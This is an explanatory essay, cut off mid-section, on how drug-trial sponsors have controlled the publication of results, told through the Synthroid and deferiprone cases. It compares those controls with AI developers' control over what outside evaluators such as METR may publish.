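# Sponsor control over publication in industry-funded clinical trials as a precedent for AI evaluation

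## What a sponsor controls in a clinical trial, and a developer in an AI evaluation

Sponsor control over publication is the power of a company that pays for a clinical trial to decide whether, when and in what form the results become public. A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. The company that hopes to sell a new drug usually pays for the trial, supplies the drug and hires the researchers, so it has a large stake in the results and considerable control over who sees them. Some companies have used that control to block or delay publication of results that would have hurt sales. Medical journals, and later legislatures, responded with rules, several of which are now about two decades old.

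Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to sign similar contracts, which let outside organisations test their models for dangerous abilities and govern what the testers may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, have sought significant control over publication because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. Medicine has decades of experience with its own contracts, much of it bad, but nobody yet has much experience of how such terms work in AI evaluation.

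### How a company-funded trial runs

The *sponsor* of a clinical trial is the company or body that pays for it. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of a standard that drug regulators in many countries share, the sponsor also starts and manages the trial and is responsible for the reliability of its data.

The sponsor chooses the *investigator*, the researcher who runs the trial and is responsible for its patients, often a doctor at a university hospital. Large trials need many hospitals. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trials with industry involvement, of which 589 ran at more than one centre. An investigator in such a trial typically sees the patients at one hospital, while the data from all the hospitals go to the company.

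Before anyone enrols, the two sides agree on a protocol and a contract. The *protocol* is the written plan for who may take part, what the staff will measure and how the statisticians will analyse it. It also names a *primary outcome*, the one result that will be used to test the treatment, such as the number of heart attacks within two years. Naming it in advance makes it harder to search through fifty measurements afterwards for one that looks good. The contract covers money and duties. In it, the investigator agrees to follow the protocol, keep the records and let the sponsor's monitors and government inspectors see the originals.

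Either document can limit publication, and an investigator who objects has little bargaining power. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets conditions for publication in leading medical journals, described the problem in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2007), a statement it first issued in 2001. Many researchers accept harsh terms, the editors wrote, because they know that if they don't, "the sponsor will find someone else who will".

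Once patients enrol, chance decides whether each gets the new drug or a comparison, which may be an older drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). This *randomisation* tends to make the groups alike in everything except the treatment, so a clear difference between them at the end is probably due to the drug. In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment, so the investigator may have little idea how the trial is going until it is over.

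Staff at each hospital enter their measurements into a data system, usually one that the sponsor provides. After the last patient has finished, statisticians who work for the sponsor typically learn which treatment each patient received and run the analysis, following a plan for which the sponsor is responsible. The results go into a long technical report for drug regulators and a manuscript for a medical journal. The journal article is all that most doctors will ever see of the trial. The Council of Science Editors' guidance, *Sponsor Roles and Responsibilities*, lists publication planning, authorship and the choice of journal among the matters in which sponsors take part. Of the 328 industry-sponsored trials that Kasenda and colleagues could trace to a journal article, 253 had at least one company employee among the authors.

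### Five points of control

Custody of the data comes first, because investigators can't publish data they don't have. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get the protocols and related documents of 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The company owned all the data in 20 trials, the investigators owned the data in 6, and ownership was unclear in the other 16. Investigators owned the data in none of the 32 trials where companies were the main or only sponsor. The European Medicines Agency guideline bars a sponsor from having exclusive control of data as they come in, so that nobody can alter them undetected, but this rule doesn't give investigators a right to publish.

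The analysis is a separate point of control because two honest statisticians can get different answers from the same dataset. Somebody has to decide which patients to exclude, how to treat those who dropped out, and which result to put first in the abstract. Under the guideline, the sponsor should make these choices in advance and record any later departure from the plan in the technical report. An investigator who has only the sponsor's summary tables cannot check the analysis.

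A confidentiality clause in a trial contract forbids the investigator to disclose the sponsor's information. A *consent clause* forbids publication without the sponsor's written permission, which in effect gives the sponsor a veto. (The dispute over the thyroid drug Synthroid centered on one.) Such clauses are still in use despite the journal editors' objections. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, the published protocol of a trial that tests injections of donor tissue for back pain, makes the data the "exclusive property of the sponsor". Neither the investigator nor anyone else may publish the results without the sponsor's prior written consent. The sponsor may publish "in its sole discretion", and it plans to do so within 12 months of the end of the trial but does not commit to it.

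It is hard to tell how often sponsors can veto a paper rather than only review it. Kasenda and colleagues found some mention of a publication agreement in 456 of their 647 protocols, which dated from 2000 to 2003. In 393 of those 456, the company had the right to disapprove a manuscript or at least to review it. They had meant to count the two rights separately, but the wording of the protocols was too ambiguous. That ambiguity is itself a problem, because an investigator with an awkward result and no lawyer may well assume that the sponsor has a veto and decide not to publish.

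The *review window* is a fixed period in which the sponsor may read and comment on a report before publication. Even the journal editors accept this control, and the ICMJE statement allows about 30 to 60 days so that a company can file for patents. How much control the window gives depends on what the company can do after reading the draft. In the Danish sample, the sponsor could review manuscripts in 30 of the 42 trials and could delay publication in 21. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that in 13 trials the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which gave the sponsor something close to a veto.

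Last, the sponsor can end the trial. In 23 of the 42 Danish trials it could do so for any reason, and in at least 8 it could look at the data while the trial was running. A company with both powers could drop a trial that was going badly before it produced a clear answer, or stop one when the results looked favorable. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which trials that stopped early for benefit overstated the effect by 29% compared with trials of the same treatment that did not stop early. They also cite drotrecogin alfa, an Eli Lilly drug that regulators approved based on a trial that stopped early because the drug seemed to work. A later trial found no significant benefit, and the company withdrew the drug from the US market in 2011.

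Outsiders rarely learn about these terms. In the 30 Danish trials that limited the investigators' right to publish, no consent form mentioned the limits. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 journal articles whose authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contained a restriction. Both samples are old, and contracts may have improved since, though the Danish figures show little change up to 2013. An earlier study had found limits on publication in 41 of 44 industry trials from 2004, and the later one found them in 29 of 32.

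### Why unfavourable results matter

A doctor treating a patient can't run her own trial, so she relies on published ones, or on guidelines that experts have based on them. An unfavourable result is as useful to her as a favourable one. She may learn from it that an older, cheaper drug works just as well, or that the new one harms some of the people who take it.

Suppose a company runs several trials of a drug that does nothing. Some of them can make the drug look good by chance. If the company publishes only those, a conscientious doctor who reads everything in print will conclude that the drug works, even though every paper she read may be honest. This is an example of *publication bias*, the distortion of the public record that occurs when favourable results get published more often than unfavourable ones. Careful reading does little to correct for it, since the missing trials may leave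 no trace in the journals.

Many clinical trials go unpublished. Of the 647 that Kasenda and colleagues followed, 388 had produced a full journal article by April 2013, roughly a decade after ethics committees approved them. This alone doesn't show that sponsors are to blame, because trials also go unpublished when too few patients enroll or the researchers move on to other work. In this sample, the share published in a journal was 60% for both company-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials. But other studies that Kasenda and colleagues cite found that industry trials were less likely to be published, and that the direction of a result can affect whether anyone publishes it.

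### The same five points in an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the company that built a model (the *developer*) gives an outside organisation (the *evaluator*) access to it, often before release. The evaluator may test what the model can do, or whether it takes actions that no human intended and whether anyone would notice. It may also review the developer's own safety claims. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does both. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. Developers can therefore influence METR more through access than through money. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, which no outsider could have tested without their agreement.

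The contract behind this is the *access agreement*. In a basic agreement, the developer provides a model or internal information, the evaluator promises to keep certain things secret, and the two agree on what the evaluator may publish. Early agreements strongly favoured secrecy. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, were all under non-disclosure agreements and gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. More recent agreements let the evaluator publish but allow the developer some *redaction*, the removal of information from the report before publication, as with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Developers have a serious reason to want redaction, because some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*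 (2026) points out, and some of it is commercially sensitive.

| Point of control | Sponsor in a clinical trial | Developer in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the data | Often owns the full dataset | Holds the model and the internal records |
| The analysis | Sets the analysis plan and usually runs the analysis | Chooses what evidence the evaluator can analyse |
| Confidentiality and consent clauses | Can forbid disclosure, or publication without its permission | Can forbid disclosure, or require redactions |
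| Review window | Reads the manuscript first, and can sometimes delay it | Reads the report first, to decide on redactions |
| Power to end the work | Can stop the trial, often for any reason | Can withdraw access, or refuse it for the next model |

The two cases match more closely in some rows than in others. A developer has, if anything, more control over custody of the data than a sponsor does. A hospital keeps its own patients' records, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic work in the company's offices and on its equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). An evaluator has more control over the analysis than many investigators do, because it usually writes its own conclusions, though only from the evidence it gets to see. The last row fits least well, because a sponsor that stops a trial must answer to patients and regulators, while a developer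 can decline to start an evaluation. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, until after release (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026).

Medical journals responded to sponsor control by refusing to publish trials whose sponsors could veto the results. Public databases began to list trials before they started, and laws then required sponsors to post their results. Each measure relied on something particular to medicine, such as a journal that researchers badly wanted to publish in or a regulator whose approval the company needed. The question is which of these measures would still work in an agreement between an AI developer and the people who test its models.

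## Synthroid: a contract that required the sponsor's consent to publish

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, the synthetic thyroid hormone that people take when their own thyroid makes too little. In 1990, researchers paid by its maker found that three cheaper products delivered the hormone just as well. Their contract required the company's consent to publish, and the paper did not appear until April 1997.

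Much of the detail comes from Drummond Rennie's editorial *Thyroid Storm* (1997). Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, the American medical journal that eventually published the trial. He wasn't neutral, since the paper had earlier been withdrawn from JAMA at the last minute, but he cites letters and memos from the company, the university and the regulator. An earlier account by the consumer group Public Citizen, *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*, agrees with his on most points.

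### A contract that nobody screened

Synthroid dominated a US market worth about $600 million a year, although competing versions had been on sale for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no approved standard for deciding whether two levothyroxine tablets were interchangeable. Synthroid's manufacturer claimed its rivals' tablets were not equivalent to its own.

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which then made the drug, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to test that claim. (Public Citizen dates the first approach to March 1986.) Dong must have looked like a safe choice, because she had recently reported that the hormone content of thyroid products varied widely and had recommended two brands, including Synthroid. Both she and Flint expected the study to favor Synthroid. Flint paid $250,000 for the work, according to *Release of Study Ends Drug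 Fracas* (Sternberg 1997).

Dong signed the contract in May 1988. It specified the trial's design and statistical analysis. It also made the data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint.

The University of California did not allow such terms. Its rules gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a manuscript, plus another 60 if it wanted to file for a patent. Dong told Rennie that she had assumed the clause was routine, and clauses like it were common. Until 1993 the university had no general requirement for a central office to review these contracts, so its lawyers saw this one only after she had signed it. According to Public Citizen, the first university lawyer to read the contract said that it would not stop her from publishing and that the university would defend her if there was trouble.

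### The trial and the test of equivalence

In *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) compared four levothyroxine products in 22 women with hypothyroidism whose hormone levels were already normal on the drug. Each woman took two brand-name products (Synthroid and its rival Levoxine) and two generics for six weeks each, in random order and at her usual dose. This let the researchers compare the products within the same person, which is why such a small trial could give a useful answer. Half of a dose of levothyroxine is still in the body after about a week, so six weeks left time for most of the previous product to clear. The main investigators did not know which product was which until they had finished the analysis.

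Two products are *bioequivalent* if they get the same drug into the blood in about the same amount and at about the same speed. The team took blood samples and plotted the hormone level over time. The area under that curve reflects how much of the drug the body absorbed, and the height and timing of the peak reflect how quickly the body absorbed it.

Suppose that the average area is 95 units for a generic and 100 for Synthroid, a ratio of 0.95. With so few patients, the true ratio could easily be a bit higher or lower, so statisticians put a 90% confidence interval around the estimate, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The FDA's test requires the whole interval to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. (The upper limit is 1/0.8, so the result is the same whichever product goes on top.) If the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.00, the generic passes. If the measurements were more erratic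 and the interval ran from 0.78 to 1.16, the generic would fail, even though the ratio is still 0.95.

Dong and colleagues found that every pair of products in the trial passed, with relative figures of 0.95 to 1.07, well inside the limits. Synthroid produced a somewhat higher peak of the thyroid hormone triiodothyronine, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the four products were interchangeable for most patients, and calculated that switching from Synthroid to the others might save $356 million a year. They did not claim that the result held for every levothyroxine tablet on the market.

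### Four years of complaints

Boots Pharmaceuticals took over Flint while the study was under way. Its staff visited about three times a year to check the work and raised only small problems. The one early sign of trouble came in January 1989, when Boots asked for preliminary results from a parallel laboratory comparison of the tablets. Massachusetts was then considering adding a competitor's product to its list of drugs. Dong's team refused because sharing the results would have revealed which product was which and ruined the comparison.

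Dong sent Boots the full results at the end of 1990. Over the next four years, Rennie writes, the company cited scores of supposed deficiencies in how the team had chosen patients, run its assays and analysed the data. Some concerned procedures the protocol had never called for. Boots also alleged ethical breaches, but did not respond when the university asked for specifics to investigate. Boots sent its complaints to the chancellor, all the vice-chancellors and several heads of department.

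Two university inquiries found only minor, easily corrected problems. In August 1994 the university told Boots that there was no reason to suppress the manuscript. Dong's team had made numerous changes to satisfy the company and had already submitted the paper to JAMA in April. Five reviewers read it, more than usual, and the journal accepted it in November for publication on 25 January 1995. On 13 January Dong withdrew it, citing "impending legal action" by Boots.

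### Why the university changed its advice

The university now had a different lawyer and more money at stake, though the science had not changed. A buyer was considering Boots' drug business, and bad news about its most important product could lower the price. The university thought Boots might claim large damages if the paper came out. It now held that the contract overrode a professor's general right to publish, advised the authors to withdraw the paper, and told them it would not defend them if Boots sued.

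Public Citizen reports that Gilbert Mayor, a research director at Boots, telephoned Dong's senior co-author, Francis Greenspan, in autumn 1994 and threatened to sue both the university and the authors. Boots denied making any such threat. It may not have needed to make one, because the consent clause was in writing and a university lawyer could work out the risk of a lawsuit herself.

Rennie thought the university had got this badly wrong. He conceded that, on a narrow view, Dong had signed away her rights, against university rules, and had to live with it. But he argued that Flint had gone to a university knowing that researchers there had a duty to publish, and that the clause conflicted with the university's regulations and with the purpose of the rest of the contract. The university could therefore have asked a judge for a *declaratory judgment*, a ruling on what a contract means that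 a party can seek before anyone sues for damages. If the judge had found the clause unreasonable, Dong could have published safely.

The university did raise this idea with the researchers, but they expected a long court battle and feared facing a later lawsuit alone. Rennie also suggested that the researchers simply publish and the university support them. He pointed out that California law required the university to defend its employees, and doubted that Boots would have sued, given the publicity.

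He was probably right about the publicity, judging by how the company behaved once the story came out. The legal argument is harder to assess because no court ever ruled on the clause. A judge might well have held an experienced researcher to what she had signed. But asking a court to rule would have cost the university far less than losing a damages claim, and other universities would have learned from either ruling whether similar clauses could be enforced.

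### What moved Knoll

BASF, a German chemical company, bought Boots' drug business in March 1995 for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll. That summer, with Dong's paper withdrawn, Mayor and two co-authors published a 16-page reanalysis of the data from Dong's team in the *American Journal of Therapeutics*, a new journal of which Mayor was an associate editor. They neither listed nor thanked the people who had done the study. They included a table of 18 "major study limitations" and concluded that the products were "therapeutically inequivalent". The article contradicted Dong and made it much harder for her to publish, because journals rarely print results that have already appeared elsewhere.

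The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story on 25 April 1996. On 7 November the FDA intervened over a 1992 article by Mayor and another Boots researcher, Berg. They had given healthy volunteers Synthroid and Levoxine, followed them for 48 hours and reported a difference in absorption. They had also written that proving the drugs similar would require a more complex trial in people with hypothyroidism. In a July 1995 letter, Knoll said it knew of no such trial, though the same letter dismissed Dong's work as worthless. The FDA replied that Dong's study was exactly this kind of trial. It concluded that Knoll had broken federal law by misbranding Synthroid.

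On 25 November 1996 Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, met the university's chancellor and agreed not to block the paper. Louis Sullivan, a former US health secretary, accompanied Eckert. Rennie's editorial mistakenly called Sullivan a member of Knoll's board, and JAMA later printed a correction. JAMA published the paper in April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside one letter from Knoll apologising for blocking it and another disputing its conclusions.

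In the apology, which Sternberg quotes, Eckert said that many doctors had accepted the newspaper's account as fact and that publication would let them judge the study for themselves. He also said the company had come to understand the importance of academic freedom. Rennie mentioned a less flattering possibility, that Knoll wanted to appease the FDA and had already got what it needed from the delay. The dates fit Rennie's explanation better. Knoll held out for seven months after the newspaper article but for only 18 days after the FDA's letter, and by then the sale of Boots was long over.

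### Knoll's case against the analysis

Knoll kept criticizing the study even after agreeing to its publication. The FDA's *Synthroid Meeting Minutes* (1997) record that the company argued at a December 1996 meeting, among other things, that 17 patients lacked hormone readings the protocol required, that some had not taken their tablets as instructed, and that the team had not controlled for food. Its most interesting objection, which Mayor had developed in the reanalysis, concerned the hormone the body makes itself.

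A blood test can't separate the levothyroxine in a tablet from the same hormone made by the thyroid gland. Suppose the gland contributes 60 units, tablet A adds 40 and tablet B adds 30. The totals are 100 and 90, for a ratio of 0.90, which is within the limits for equivalence. Subtracting the gland's 60 from both, which is called *baseline correction*, gives a ratio of 30/40, or 0.75, which is outside the limits. Without this correction, the body's own hormone pulls every ratio towards 1 and makes different tablets look alike. Mayor and his co-authors agreed that the four products were equivalent on the uncorrected figures. The differences they reported came from the corrected figures and from thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), a pituitary hormone that doctors use to adjust the dose.

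The FDA later adopted baseline correction. At a public meeting transcribed in the FDA's *Equivalence of Levothyroxine Sodium Products* (2005), James Hennessey of Brown Medical School described a study in which 36 healthy volunteers took single doses of 600, 450 and 400 micrograms of the same product. Without correction, all three doses passed as equivalent, even though the largest was 50% larger than the smallest. With correction, the test distinguished the 600 microgram dose from the other two, but not 450 from 400. An FDA official told the meeting that the agency required every applicant to correct for baseline. The FDA's *Draft Guidance on Levothyroxine Sodium* (2014) recommends subtracting the average of three measurements taken before the dose.

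Knoll's point about method was serious, but it is less clear that it applied to this trial. The FDA's method is for healthy people who take one large dose after a period without the drug, so any hormone in their blood beforehand is their own. Dong's patients took a tablet every day, so much of the hormone in their blood before any given tablet came from earlier ones. Subtracting it would remove part of what the trial was meant to compare. In Mayor's paper the correction produced negative amounts of hormone, which is one reason Dong's team had thought it inappropriate. Public Citizen argued that treatment essentially shuts down a patient's own production. But at the 2005 meeting Paul Ladenson, the president of the American Thyroid Association, said that most treated patients still make some hormone. If he was right, the real differences between Dong's four products were probably somewhat larger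 than her figures suggest.

Later evidence mostly favours her conclusion. By 2005 three other levothyroxine products had passed baseline-corrected bioequivalence tests against Synthroid. That doesn't prove she was right about the tablets of the late 1980s, because manufacturers had since reformulated their products to meet tighter FDA standards. *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels* found that similar shares of adults with mild thyroid disease reached normal TSH levels on generic and brand-name drugs.

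### Whether a good objection can justify a veto

Eckert told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". His worry had some basis, because doctors adjust levothyroxine in steps as small as 9%, and too much or too little can do harm. If a bad study had persuaded doctors that all tablets were the same, some patients might have been harmed.

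But the objection was a reason to publish a rebuttal, which Knoll could have done without a veto. Other specialists needed to read both Dong and Mayor to judge which of them had handled the baseline properly. The consent clause let the company stop Dong from making her case, even after Mayor had made his. It also meant the company did not have to separate its good objection from its bad ones. Boots raised scores of complaints, and the university found almost no merit in them. In an open exchange, the weak complaints would have hurt the company's credibility, but with a veto it lost nothing by making them.

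Knoll also had too much at stake to judge the study. The contract it had inherited specified the statistical analysis, and it began to attack the study only after the results were in. Rennie found it hard to believe that Knoll would have gone to such lengths if Synthroid had come out ahead. Knoll also profited while the study remained unpublished. Public Citizen found that in April 1996 the company was running an advertisement claiming that "no adequate and well-controlled studies" had shown levothyroxine products to be equivalent. Knoll could dispute that Dong's trial was adequate, but pharmacists reading the advertisement could not check because Knoll had blocked publication.

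A veto is easier to defend when publication could cause damage that no later rebuttal would undo, for instance by giving instructions to an attacker. Publishing the hormone levels of 22 women carried no such risk.

### What the delay cost, and who paid

The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost of the delay to US consumers at more than $2 billion, or roughly $356 million a year for the more than six years between the results and the paper. The true cost was probably lower, because many doctors would have kept prescribing Synthroid anyway, as they did after 1997. Lurie, in *Testimony on Levothyroxine Sodium (Synthroid) Therapeutic Equivalence*, told the FDA that Synthroid still accounted for 82% of levothyroxine prescriptions in March 2005. He blamed the manufacturer's continued efforts to sow doubt, along with FDA rules that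 let pharmacists substitute one product for another only if the two had been tested against each other.

Patients and insurers sued, claiming that the company had overcharged them by hiding the evidence. A first settlement offered $98 million, and up to $37 million more if enough people applied. Knoll did not admit wrongdoing, according to The Pharma Letter's *Knoll to settle Synthroid lawsuit*. The judge rejected the deal in 1998, partly because consumers might have received less than $13 each. In August 2000 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Synthroid Marketing Litigation* (2000), approved a new one:

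| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Consumers | $87.4 million |
| Insurers and other payers | $45.5 million |
| State attorneys general | Over $45 million |
| Pharmacy industry, over five years | About $27 million |

Sources differ on the states' share. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported $41.8 million for 37 states in *Knoll Synthroid settlement* and later $48.1 million in *Synthroid marketing settlement*. About 778,000 consumers had filed potentially valid claims, and each stood to get at least $55, or $84 if they had started buying the drug before 1995. They were paid in autumn 2003, after appeals ended, according to *Synthroid Marketing*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms that represented them.

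The four sums total about $205 million. The court put Synthroid's share of a $600 million market at 70 to 90%, so the company paid less than half of one year's sales after delaying the paper for more than six years. Even with legal fees and bad publicity, blocking the paper may well have been profitable.

### How common it was, and what Rennie wanted done

Rennie called the case extreme but cited two surveys to show that milder versions were common. In the first, almost 20% of about 2,100 life science researchers said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of the 410 who had, 28% said one purpose was to slow the spread of "undesired results". This group is about 5% of everyone surveyed, and it includes researchers who delayed their own disappointing findings without pressure from a sponsor. The second survey covered research centres that universities ran with industry,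 where 35% of the signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from a publication, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both. Rennie also mentioned Nancy Olivieri, a researcher in Toronto whose dispute with a sponsor was still going on.

He mainly recommended that researchers never sign a contract that gives the sponsor a veto. He didn't think they could manage this alone, so he wanted universities to forbid such clauses, check contracts for them before anyone signs, and defend staff who publish. Since a sponsor could take its money to a less scrupulous university, he also wanted the national associations of universities and medical schools to agree on common standards.

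Rennie also worried that professional societies could become dependent on a single sponsor, and suggested that they take no more than 5% of their funding from any one. The American Thyroid Association got over 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll. Its members debated whether to ask the company to release the paper, and narrowly voted not to. They could not discuss the study's merits because they had not read the paper, and Greenspan, one of their most distinguished colleagues, stayed away from the debate partly because the contract forbade him to talk about the study.

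UCSF issued guidelines against consent clauses in autumn 1995, and leading medical journals jointly addressed the problem in 2001. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* reports that most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay publication only for a limited time, usually less than six months, to protect confidential information and prepare patents. But such standards work only if nearly everyone adopts them. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of 107 US medical schools in which about 85% said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. The other 15% would accept one, so a company that wanted a veto could still find a willing school.

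## Deferiprone: a confidentiality clause against a duty to warn patients

Nancy Olivieri, the Toronto researcher whom Rennie mentioned, had a more urgent reason to speak than Dong did. She believed that the experimental drug deferiprone was not working for some of the patients in her trials, and she wanted to tell them. In May 1996 the drug's maker, the Canadian company Apotex, stopped the trials and threatened legal action if she told the patients.

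Her patients had thalassaemia major, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little working haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They need regular transfusions to survive. Each transfusion adds iron that the body can't easily remove, and the buildup eventually damages the liver and heart. To prevent this, patients take a *chelator*, a drug that binds iron so that it can leave the body. Deferoxamine, the standard chelator in the early 1990s, was effective, but patients had to infuse it slowly under the skin five to seven days a week, and some stopped treatment. Deferiprone, also called L1, was a pill. It was also cheap to make, and most people with thalassaemia live in the Mediterranean region, the Middle East and southern Asia, where the cost of deferoxamine limited its use.

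The fullest account of the dispute is the 2001 report of an inquiry by Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). CAUT had backed Olivieri, so the inquiry was not obviously neutral. But the three worked unpaid, on terms meant to keep them independent, and they criticised CAUT for stepping in too late. They quote the contracts and letters at length, so readers can check many of their conclusions against the original wording.

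### Three trials and three contracts

Olivieri had signed two contracts with confidentiality clauses, but neither covered the trial in which she found the risk. Even so, people often say that her contract forbade her to disclose it.

That trial began in 1989 as a publicly funded pilot study of patients who could not or would not keep up with deferoxamine. Olivieri then wanted to run a larger, randomised trial. The Medical Research Council of Canada declined to fund it alone and suggested she find a company to share the cost. Her co-investigator Gideon Koren approached Apotex through Michael Spino, an old colleague who had recently joined the company. Apotex acquired the commercial rights to the drug, helped pay for the new trial (LA-01), and supplied free pills for the pilot study, which became LA-03. A third trial, LA-02, ran mainly in Italy. Olivieri helped design and oversee it as a paid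 consultant, but had no patients in it.

| Trial | Purpose | Olivieri's contract | Confidentiality clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-01 | Compare deferiprone with deferoxamine in 66 patients | April 1993 | Until one year after the contract ended |
| LA-02 | Measure known short-term side effects | June 1995 (consulting) | Until three years after the contract ended |
| LA-03 | Follow the pilot patients over the long term | October 1995 | None |

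The LA-01 clause made everything the investigators learned "secret and confidential" and required Apotex's written approval for any publication. It let them give unpublished information to regulators to get the drug approved, but it had no exception for informing patients. CAUT reads the clause as a ban that ended a year after the contract did. But the wording is loose enough that a company could argue that anything learned in that period stayed secret permanently.

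The hospital's research ethics board, which must approve trials on patients there, did not review this contract. It approved the protocol, which encouraged the investigators to publish and let Apotex review their papers but not block them.

The LA-03 contract had no confidentiality clause, and it stated that it "supplants any other previous agreement" on those patients. CAUT concluded that Apotex had no contractual basis for threatening Olivieri over the LA-03 data, and that nobody seems to have realized this as the dispute developed. *Institutional conflict of interest* (Schafer, 2020) still says that Apotex relied on the 1993 contract, and corrects this only in a footnote.

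Olivieri later called signing the 1993 clause a "very, very naïve mistake". But the University of Toronto's policy at the time expressly allowed a sponsor to block publication for 12 months, whereas Dong's university had rules against the clause she signed. The hospital or the university would probably have approved Olivieri's contract if she had shown it to them.

### Loss of effect

The main measure of success in LA-03 was the amount of iron in each patient's liver, which the researchers checked about once a year. The early results were good. In April 1995, Olivieri and her colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 21 patients who had taken deferiprone for an average of 3.1 years. Iron stayed in a safe range in all 11 patients who started there and fell to a safe range in 8 of the other 10.

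Newer measurements already looked worse. In January 1995 six of the 21 patients had more liver iron than the researchers expected, and by August ten showed signs that the drug was losing its effect. By February 1996 Olivieri and Gary Brittenham, an iron specialist in Cleveland, counted 12 such patients out of 19, having left out two with milder disease. Liver iron was still rising in three of the 12. In six it had levelled off above 7 milligrams per gram of dry liver tissue, which is higher than doctors want, and in the other three above 15, where the risk of complications and death is much greater.

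Spino, looking at the same data, thought that about 75% of the patients were responding adequately. He and Olivieri were partly making different comparisons. Spino pointed out that these patients had failed to keep up with deferoxamine, so a pill that held their iron steady might be much better than nothing. Olivieri answered that some of them could take deferoxamine. She had already withdrawn eight patients from the trial because their iron was too high. Spino's argument is a fair reason for keeping the drug available, but it doesn't help much with whether to tell patients, because someone deciding whether to try the infusions again would want to know that the pill might not be working.

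On 12 February Spino, of Apotex, agreed that the ethics board needed to see the data, but two days later he called a report to the board "premature" and asked Olivieri to recast hers as an interim summary of variable responses. She offered to attach Apotex's letters to her report, and reported to the board in March. On 9 April the board's chair, Stanley Zlotkin, told her to revise the patients' consent forms and to inform the Canadian regulator and the patients' other doctors.

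Spino objected that Zlotkin was acting on partial information and asked for a meeting of the full board. Zlotkin replied that he had to ensure "full disclosure when unexpected study findings are identified". The hospital's procedures let the chair act alone in special circumstances, but Spino's request was reasonable, and a full meeting would have made the decision harder to attack.

### Apotex ends the trials

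On 8 May Spino was still asking Olivieri for a budget to extend LA-01, whose contract had expired in April. On 20 May she sent the revised forms to the board and to Apotex, with a letter telling patients that the drug had kept iron at acceptable levels "in only a minority of patients". On 24 May Apotex terminated both Toronto trials, ended her consulting contract and demanded that the hospital pharmacy return its pills.

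In a voicemail that day, Spino told her that the statement about a minority of patients was incorrect and that she would face legal action if she tried to convey it. He wrote to Brittenham in June that Apotex "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". In 1998 the company gave regulators a different reason for ending the trials, saying that Olivieri had committed serious protocol violations. CAUT took no position on whether she had, but it quoted a letter in which Apotex said it had detected the "vast majority" of the violations after it ended the trials, so they are unlikely to have been the reason for ending them.

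The LA-03 contract let Apotex end that trial whenever it chose. Neither trial's protocol had a plan for the patients if Apotex stopped, so the university's dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, had to improvise one. In June he persuaded Apotex to supply the drug under a Canadian emergency programme for unapproved medicines. Patients who seemed to be benefiting could continue if Olivieri told them about the new risk and they accepted it. Apotex refused to restart the trials, although its own expert panel urged it to, and in October it stopped supplying the drug again. Supplies remained irregular into early 1997.

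### The risk to the liver

Doctors who used the emergency programme had to report adverse reactions, so Olivieri kept monitoring her patients. She also gathered old liver biopsies from 19 people who had been in LA-03, and the pathologist Ross Cameron compared each patient's samples over time. In some patients, *fibrosis*, or scarring, had progressed. By mid-January 1997 he thought deferiprone was probably the cause. He then spent about two weeks rechecking his analysis, because a mistake would frighten patients needlessly and expose Olivieri to legal retaliation.

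Her lawyers, from a mutual defence organisation for doctors, advised her to inform Apotex first and wait for its response before telling anyone else. But she told Apotex and began telling patients on the same day, 4 February. Apotex asked for a delay and then warned her through a lawyer not to communicate the risk to anyone, at least until its own consultant had reviewed the data. She was more cautious with the regulators and, on her lawyers' advice, sent them the report on 24 February, nearly three weeks after she began telling patients.

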